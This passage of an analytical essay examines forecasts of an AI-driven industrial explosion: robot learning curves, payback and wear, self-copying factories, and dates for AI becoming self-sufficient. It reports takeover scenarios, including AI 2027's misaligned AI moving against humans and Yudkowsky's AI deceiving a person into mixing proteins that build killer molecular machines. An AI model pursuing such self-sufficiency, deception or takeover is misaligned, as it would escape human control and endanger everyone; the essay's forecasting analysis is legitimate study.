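The learning rate matters as much as the initial speed, but no trustworthy data on it exist for robots. Davidson and Hadshar cite an estimate by the investment firm ARK Invest that would put m at 1, but ARK doesn't publish the data behind it.

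No learning curve can continue at the same rate forever. With m at 3 and a first doubling of one year, an infinite number of doublings would fit into less than five years. Davidson and Hadshar have a similar problem when they extend their curve to 100 trillion robots, the number they think 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching Earth could power. By then, the robots double every few hours in their middle case and in less than a second in their most aggressive case. They also warn that other equipment, such as the factories, might improve more slowly and so slow the growth in robots.

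Some estimates of a more realistic limit come from biology. Fruit flies have brains, and their numbers can double in days. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also cites duckweed, a floating plant that can double its mass in under 48 hours, and a species of bacterium that can double in less than ten minutes. These examples show that complicated things can copy themselves quickly. But fruit flies eat yeast and fruit, which already contain the sugars and proteins they need, whereas robots have to be built starting from ore. Duckweed needs only light, water and simple nutrients, but it can't make anything except more duckweed.

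Small size also helps living things reproduce quickly. A reader of the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* applied this to a machine shop that makes all its own equipment. He estimated that a full-sized shop staffed by people would take about a year to copy itself. He thought a shop built at a fifth of the usual size, running day and night with shorter-lived machines, would take about five weeks, because many industrial processes are faster on a smaller scale. Ovens and electric motors don't speed up in the same way, and somebody would still have to use the small machines to build larger ones.

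Binder expects faster growth even from methods that people have already used. An automated factory needs no offices or canteens, and when output doubles every year there is little reason to build machines that last 30 years. Older methods could also help if robots made labour cheap, since a steel mill from 1947 used more workers but less machinery per tonne of steel than a modern one. With these changes, Binder's central estimate is a doubling time of four to eight months.

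To go much faster, machines would need a better source of energy. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates how long a power source takes to produce the energy needed to build it. In an electrified economy running on current solar panels, this takes 1.6 years, counting the whole supply chain, and the economy doubles in about 1.4 years. Binder also designs a much lighter solar system that lasts only one year. With storage and a 1,000-kilometre power line, it would produce the energy needed to build it in about ten days, and it could double in 13 to 16 days, allowing for the factories that make it. But the design relies on types of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale, and it covers only energy. Binder accepts that robots and chips have longer supply chains and might take longer to double.

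### Payback and wear

Binder's article calculates that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks. If it replaces a worker who costs $30 an hour, it has to work for:

$30,000 ÷ $30 = 1,000 hours

A robot that never stopped would take about six weeks. One that worked around the clock at half a person's speed would take about 12 weeks, and one that worked 40 hours a week would take 25 weeks. The six-week figure also assumes that somebody would otherwise pay for the work at every hour, and it leaves out repairs, electricity and the cost of computing.

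*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* assumes that a robot could replace a worker who earns $50,000 a year and bring in at least $250,000 a year. It concludes that the number of robots could double within months if their owners spent the earnings on more robots and factory construction caused no delays.

An economy takes longer to double than a robot takes to pay for itself, because the robot also needs a factory to work in, machines to operate and a power station to supply them, all of which take much longer to repay their cost. In Binder's model, the robot pays for itself in six weeks, but the whole economy takes about a year to double. The payback time would also lengthen as robots became common, because competition among them would push down the price of their work.

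Binder's larger model is optimistic in the same way, since it assumes that each robot does the work of about four people. His case with tenfold costs, in which a $300,000 robot replaces four people, also covers a $75,000 robot that replaces one, along with ten times the computing. Growth on that scale still happens if robots turn out no more productive than human workers, but it is slower.

The payback calculation also implies that a robot must work for at least 1,000 hours to repay its price. A $30,000 robot that lasted 1,250 hours, about as long as Figure's BMW trial, would earn $37,500, leaving $7,500 for all other costs. Working around the clock, it would wear out in seven and a half weeks, so a fleet of a million would need 7 million replacements a year just to stay the same size. If each robot lasted 20,000 hours, which nobody has yet shown a humanoid can do, the fleet would need fewer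 than half a million replacements a year.

Wear matters less for the other equipment. Binder's main calculation assumes that machines wear out at the same rate however hard they are run. If wear instead rose in line with output, growth with plants staffed day and night would be only 2.5 percentage points lower, at roughly 0.82 a year rather than 0.85.

### One task in twenty

All these estimates assume AI that can do any job a person can, at a competitive cost. Binder says current systems are not close to this. He argues that an AI that could do every remote job could also run robots, since jobs such as animation and mechanical engineering require spatial reasoning and physical prediction. That may be true of planning a repair, but animation work contains little information about how a stiff bolt feels just before it snaps. Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, thinks Binder has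 shown that an industrial explosion is possible but has said very little about how likely it is. Binder partly agrees, accepting that economists who forecast slow growth could be right if full automation never happens.

Automation could also stop just short of completion. The economists Jones and Tonetti model production as a set of tasks that are all essential, so total output stays finite even if some tasks are done in infinite amounts. The least productive tasks then limit output. If machines did 19 of the 20 tasks needed to make a pump and people did the last, speeding up the machines would soon stop increasing the number of finished pumps, because people could complete the last task only so fast.

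Binder replies that the workers freed from the other 19 tasks could all move to the twentieth. Production could then grow 20-fold before it needed more people, and he expects machines to have learned the last task by then. The limit is:

possible growth in output = share of workers able to do the remaining tasks ÷ share of the work that remains

If everyone can do the remaining tasks, this gives 100 ÷ 5 = 20. But if the tasks require years of training and only 10 per cent of workers can do them, it gives 10 ÷ 5 = 2. Binder's figure therefore depends on the last jobs being easy to learn. They might be hard to learn, since they would include the tasks that had proved hardest to automate. Many could also be scattered across remote sites or depend on unwritten knowledge.

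The reply also holds only while there are people to do the twentieth task. At level 3, an AI could retrain its human workers and still oversee enormous growth. At level 4, where nobody is left, a single essential task that machines could not do would eventually stop the system.

A reader of Binder's write-up suggested that cutting-edge chips could be the bottleneck, because their supply chain is very complex and takes years to expand. Binder doubted it, since chip production is a small part of the capital that a growing economy needs, though he admitted that the problem might be hidden in his data inside a larger industry. But an industry that accounts for half a per cent of spending can still delay the rest if nobody else can do what it does, as the few companies that supply lithography parts show. Another reader thought that older kinds of chip would be much easier to make in large numbers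 and might be good enough for many robots.

Other critics object to the growth models themselves. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* criticizes earlier forecasts by Davidson and others that relied on a model in which output rises in direct proportion to capital. The one-product formula at the start of this section has that property, and so does von Neumann's model, where doubling every input doubles the output. Real economies have some inputs that nobody can double, such as land and rich ore. Binder partly addresses this objection by raising the cost of mining and energy as the economy grows, which slows growth in his model but doesn't stop it.

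An earlier Coefficient Giving report on explosive growth lists several more objections: growth of 30 per cent a year would be unprecedented, no part of the economy shows signs of it, and some of the models that predict it also predict infinite output in a finite time. The report answers that growth has sped up greatly over history, so 120 years of steady growth can't rule out another acceleration. Binder's calculation avoids the infinity because his growth rate stays constant. But a doubling time of 1.2 years means growth of about 80 per cent a year, which makes the lack of precedent a bigger problem for him. His best answer is that no past economy could manufacture its workers.

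Another reader asked who would buy all these goods, arguing that as long as people are in charge, output should grow no faster than their demand for them. Others replied that governments could use any amount of production in an arms race. An AI that wanted more machines for its own purposes would not need customers.

### Factories designed to copy themselves

Engineers were thinking about self-copying machines long before they thought about AI running the economy. In the late 1940s von Neumann described an imaginary machine surrounded by spare parts. It would follow stored instructions to assemble a second machine, then copy the instructions and give it the copy. This solved the logical problem of how a machine could reproduce, but not the industrial problem of making the parts.

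In a 1980 NASA summer study, a team designed a factory for the Moon that would build a copy of itself, starting from about 100 tonnes of equipment sent from Earth. Robots would dig up lunar soil, a chemical plant would separate it into useful materials, and workshops would turn these into parts for the second factory. Solar panels would supply the power. The team hoped the first copy would take about a year, which is close to Binder's doubling time, although they used a completely different method. NASA never built the factory, so nobody knows whether it would have worked.

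The designers thought the factory could produce roughly 90 to 96 per cent of what it needed, and they planned to send the rest, such as computer chips and precision bearings, from Earth. If these imports made up 4 per cent of each 100-tonne factory, every new copy would need 4 tonnes of them. Ten doublings would add 1,023 factories and require about 4,100 tonnes of imports, and the eleventh doubling would require about as much as the first ten together.

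An AI at level 4 that could make everything except chips would be in the same position. A stockpile of human-made chips might keep a fixed number of machines running for decades, but machines that doubled in number every year would soon use it up.

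## Forecasts of when the physical limits will lift

Machines cannot reproduce without human help until they can do the work people do, and forecasters disagree by decades about when that will happen. Some expect better AI to make existing robots useful. Others think robot hardware and slow deployment will limit progress. A few think AI could build things with engineered biology or molecular machines instead of robots. The forecasts also predict different milestones, from the first profitable humanoid robot to machines that no longer depend on people, so comparing their dates directly is misleading.

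### If better AI is enough

In January 2026 Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that self-sufficient AI, which could keep growing if every human died, might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. She thinks that if a plague killed everyone in early 2036, the machines could probably carry on for centuries. Her forecast assumes that companies automate physical work and software at the same time, and that AI becomes much more intelligent. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the systems were capable, because companies in the industry like new technology and face little consumer regulation. AI companies could also take over the work of suppliers that automated too slowly.

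The delay of only a couple of years is the easiest part of the forecast to doubt. AI companies adopt AI quickly, but self-sufficiency also requires mines, power lines and chemical plants, whose owners keep equipment for decades. A company that bought a mining business would still have to install robots in its mines.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, has a faster timeline. In it, AI automates programming and then AI research, and the resulting superintelligence builds a robot economy. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, an AI with the wrong goals could move against humans as early as 2030, once it had automated enough of the economy to survive without them.

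In *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027* (Rodriguez, 2025), Kokotajlo says he thinks a superintelligence would very quickly learn to operate robots, so the main bottleneck would be making enough of them. Its owners would convert car factories and hire millions of people, whom the AI would coach by phone. According to the interview's summary, the expansion would be about five times as fast as American mobilisation in the Second World War. American factories increased their output of military aircraft 16-fold in four years, from about 6,000 in 1940 to 96,000 in 1944. At five times the speed, the same increase would take about ten months. It would raise production of humanoids in China from the 100,000 expected in 2026 to 1.6 million a year. Kokotajlo's forecast also includes mining, construction and factory robots.

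Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead estimated in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that AI was progressing at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. At 75 per cent of that pace, an "automated coder" would arrive in mid-2027. They define this as an AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using it.

They also extrapolate from how much AI speeds up programming. Kokotajlo estimates that programmers now work twice as fast with AI, that the gain (the speed-up minus one) doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

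log₂(19) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

That points to about May 2028. Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 earlier in the year, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Halstead is more cautious, giving a 60 per cent chance by January 2030 and 80 per cent by January 2035.

These forecasts assume that progress is as fast as technically feasible and that no government slows it down. They also concern software, and the August update gives no new date for the robot economy. If the whole scenario ran at 75 per cent of its original pace, a move against humans would shift from the start of 2030 to the second half of 2031. But the speed of AI programming is weak evidence of how fast anyone can convert a car factory.

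### If robots and deployment set the pace

Lee puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10 per cent, and the chance that it never happens at 10 to 20 per cent. His median forecast is 50 years. He could imagine AI having the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years, but not enough robot bodies to use them. Even after somebody builds a prototype with all the physical abilities of a person, he expects another 10 to 20 years to pass before there are 100 million or a billion affordable, repairable robots. Given his median of 50 years, he must expect the prototype to be roughly 30 to 40 years away.

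One reason is that the human body may be hard to match with steel and plastic. Aeroplanes outdo birds in some respects, but engineers are far from building one that can land on a branch and is as energy-efficient as a bird. Lee suspects that a robot finger that heals after a cut may likewise need a different technology.

Brooks forecasts when robots will do useful work, not when AI could survive without people. In September 2025, he predicted that the first profitable use of humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks 2026), he predicts that the dexterity of deployed robots will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036, though it may improve markedly. He also stands by his 2018 forecast that dexterous robot hands will not be generally available before 2030, but he hopes they will be by 2040.

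Brooks has graded his own predictions every year since 2018, which few forecasters do. He has also collected 20 forecasts that executives made about self-driving cars around 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and he judges that none came true. His own record is weaker than he suggests. He predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with a free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, was running what looked like such a service in San Francisco eight years before that. Brooks objects that people still help the cars remotely and that the choice of stopping places is limited, but most passengers would probably call it a driverless taxi.

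Some of his criticisms of humanoids were also out of date. He wrote that they ran for minutes and couldn't recharge themselves, but in 2025 UBTech had shown one changing its own battery, and Figure claims that its humanoid can run for five hours. Neither example contradicts his forecast about hands.

In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks argues that people mistake the speed of research or hype for the speed of deployment. In his experience, a new idea takes 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. Software then typically takes 20 years or more to spread, hardware takes longer, and technologies that reshaped the economy needed over 50 years of large-scale use. When a reader suggested that these cycles were getting shorter, Brooks accused him of making the "this time is different" mistake. ChatGPT spread faster than these time scales suggest,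 reaching hundreds of millions of users within three years. But those users already had phones and computers to run it on, whereas each robot has to be manufactured.

### From prototype to wide use

Self-driving cars show how much estimates of deployment time depend on when one starts counting. Brooks heard a talk in 1987 about a car that had driven itself on a motorway near Munich. He rode in a forerunner of Waymo's cars in 2012, and by August 2026 Waymo had a licence to run about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco. This took 39 years from the demonstration, or 14 from the prototype, and the fleet is still tiny compared with the city's other traffic.

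Expansion has since sped up. Waymo served five American cities in 2025, and Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, expects it to reach its target of ten in 2026. However, Waymo stopped using freeways in May after several safety incidents. Lee recalls that about ten years ago Waymo's software already handled 99 per cent of cases correctly, but that predicting how long it would take to reach 99.99 per cent proved very hard.

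The cars still need people. Remote staff advise them when they get stuck, and gig workers earn around $20 for small jobs such as closing a door a passenger left open. On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. According to Brooks, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions but sometimes sent requests for a person to confirm what to do. The requests piled up, and waiting cars blocked the streets. If robots sent to repair a power grid needed this kind of help, a blackout could stall them too.

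Lee's other example is a much simpler machine, a box on wheels that brings people lunch at four miles an hour. Six years before his debate with Cotra, he went to George Mason University in Virginia to see these delivery robots, made by a company called Starship. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but the robots are not everywhere. Lee doesn't know exactly why, but he suspects that they needed more engineering to become reliable and easy to repair, that people had to maintain them, and that the profits were too small to pay for faster growth. Brooks counts at least three people in every robot food delivery: one who loads the food, the customer who takes it out, and a remote operator who can step in. A delivery by human courier also involves the first two, so the robot saves only the difference between paying a courier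 and paying for a share of an operator's time.

These precedents are a better guide to commercial robots than to robots built in an emergency. Small profits and cautious regulators would matter much less to a government at war, or to an AI that wanted robots for its own purposes. Russia and Ukraine went from making few small attack drones at the start of 2022 to planning to make millions in 2026, though each of these drones only has to work once. Money and urgency can speed up factory construction, but they don't remove the rare errors and breakdowns that held back Waymo and Starship.

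### How many robots each forecast needs

Cotra thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies, while Lee suggests 100 million to a billion. The market research firm IDC forecasts 750,000 humanoid shipments by 2030. In 2024, Goldman Sachs forecast about 250,000 for that year, and in 2025 Morgan Stanley predicted that more than a billion humanoids could be in use by 2050. Banks have a financial interest in the industry because they earn fees when robot companies raise money. IDC has a weaker interest, as it sells research to the technology industry. Robot makers can be more optimistic still. Brooks cites the head of one company, who expects humanoids in 10 per cent of American households by 2030, which would take about 13 million robots.

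If IDC's figure is the annual rate for 2030, output has to grow about 65 per cent a year from 100,000 in 2026. The table shows when the total built since the start of 2026 would pass various marks if output kept growing at that rate, or at two others. The slowest, which Brooks calls very high for a complex technology, is the rate at which total launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket grew over eight years. The fastest is a doubling every year, which Cotra asked Lee to imagine.

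| Growth in annual output | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38% (Falcon 9) | 2030 | 2037 | 2044 | 2051 |
| 65% (IDC) | 2030 | 2034 | 2038 | 2043 |
| 100% (Cotra's example) | 2029 | 2032 | 2035 | 2039 |

At IDC's rate, companies would have built more than 20 million humanoids by the end of 2035, enough for Cotra's forecast. They would reach Lee's 100 million in 2038. If each robot lasted only two years, the number still working would pass 100 million a year later, because most of the robots would be new.

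These are extrapolations far beyond 2030, and the IDC row implies production of 42 million humanoids in 2038, nearly half the number of motor vehicles the world now makes in a year. Even so, they suggest that the number of robots alone doesn't rule out Cotra's date. She and Lee differ more over whether the robots will be good enough. Lee agreed that once a good robot is in production, the growth in output and fall in cost are quite predictable, but he added that this doesn't solve the problem of repairs.

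### Biology and molecular machines

These calculations would not matter if AI could do without robots. Cotra thinks that superintelligent systems in a data centre could direct people and robots in laboratory research to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. In Planned Obsolescence, she imagines that AI might eventually run inside machines like bacteria, which would multiply within hours using common elements such as carbon and oxygen. She gives no separate date for this route, but finds it hard to argue that its probability is very low. Lee accepts that a sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find such a technology, though he thinks it could take decades.

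Yudkowsky described a much faster scenario in a 2022 essay. An AI designs proteins, orders them from commercial laboratories and gets an unsuspecting person to mix them. The proteins assemble themselves into a crude molecular factory, which builds tougher machines. These run on sunlight and air, spread around the world and kill everyone at once. Yudkowsky offered this as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, and expected a real one to think of something better.

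The idea of molecular factories comes largely from the engineer Eric Drexler, who proposed in the 1980s that machines could build objects by putting reactive molecules exactly where they were needed. The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley attacked the proposal in articles and letters between 2001 and 2003. He argued that the machine's "fingers" would be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit into the space where a reaction happens and too sticky to let go of what they held. Drexler answered that his designs had no such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes (which build a cell's proteins) already position molecules precisely. Smalley replied that these work in water, where nobody can make steel or a silicon crystal. Nobody has since built the general-purpose machine that Drexler described, or proved it impossible.

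Smalley's objection is much stronger against hard, dry machines than against Cotra's partly biological ones, because bacteria already exist and copy themselves. But machines based on living cells would probably share some of the cells' weaknesses, such as needing water and moderate temperatures. An AI that relied on these machines to survive would also need them to do its computing or maintain the chips that do.

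Both kinds would require physical experiments, and greater intelligence doesn't make cells grow faster. Craig Venter's institute announced the first bacterium with a synthetic genome in 2010, after a single missing DNA letter, out of about a million, delayed the team for about three months. In 2016 the institute reduced a bacterium to 473 genes and still didn't know what 149 of them did. If designing, making and testing something takes two weeks, an AI can do this only 26 times in a row each year, though it could test thousands of designs each time. Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to need far fewer experiments than people do, because it would learn more from each one. Nobody knows how many it would need, and the number could change the date by decades.

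### What would change Cotra's and Lee's minds

Cotra and Lee mostly agreed on what to watch over the next two or three years. Cotra set the molecular route aside and wanted graphs of how good robot hands are and how many humanoids companies make. She also expected general-purpose robot software to improve noticeably. Lee wanted to see how many robots there are and what they can do, and particularly how much they cost and how easy they are to repair.

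| Indicator | Where it stood in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Hands | No agreed measure; jointed hands still wear out too quickly for most industrial work |
| General robot software | Clearly better, with 56% of chores completed in unfamiliar homes in Figure's own test |
| Number of humanoids | About 17,000 shipped in 2025, and 19,000 to 41,000 in the first half of 2026, depending on who counts |
| Cost | About $3,000 for a small consumer model, $16,000 for Unitree's G1 and over $100,000 for UBTech's full-size robots |
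| Repairability | Little public data; Figure's factory trial lasted about 1,250 hours |
| Machines' share of the AI supply chain | Nobody has measured it |

Progress in robot hands varies greatly by type. Brooks reports in the scorecard that suction grippers have become much better over eight years at picking objects from jumbled piles, and now do it better than any jointed hand. Jointed hands have improved very slowly. Cotra would like to know whether $100 million could buy a great hand, because that would show whether engineers don't know how to build one or just lack customers for it.

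Durability also varies with the design. A factory in Oregon shut down one of Brooks's Sawyer robots in late 2025 after 35,236 hours of operation, equivalent to about four years of nonstop use. Brooks counts Sawyer as a humanoid, but it has one arm and no legs. No maker has published a comparable record for a robot that walks and has jointed fingers.

Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots, even ones that were not amazing, would be a sign that he was wrong. Current growth partly meets that test. If China makes 100,000 in 2026, that will be nearly six times the number shipped worldwide in 2025. But Lee was imagining cheap, reliable robots that could do most jobs despite poor hands, and many of today's buyers want theirs for research, display or collecting data.

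Cotra and Lee would also interpret progress in the supply chain differently. Cotra would count any machine that took over human work, so driverless mining trucks and Meta's cabling robots would both support her forecast. Lee expects specialised machines to do 95 to 99 per cent of many jobs while companies keep hiring people for the rest. If robotics advanced rapidly but produced few humanoids, he would take that as a sign that people were still essential.
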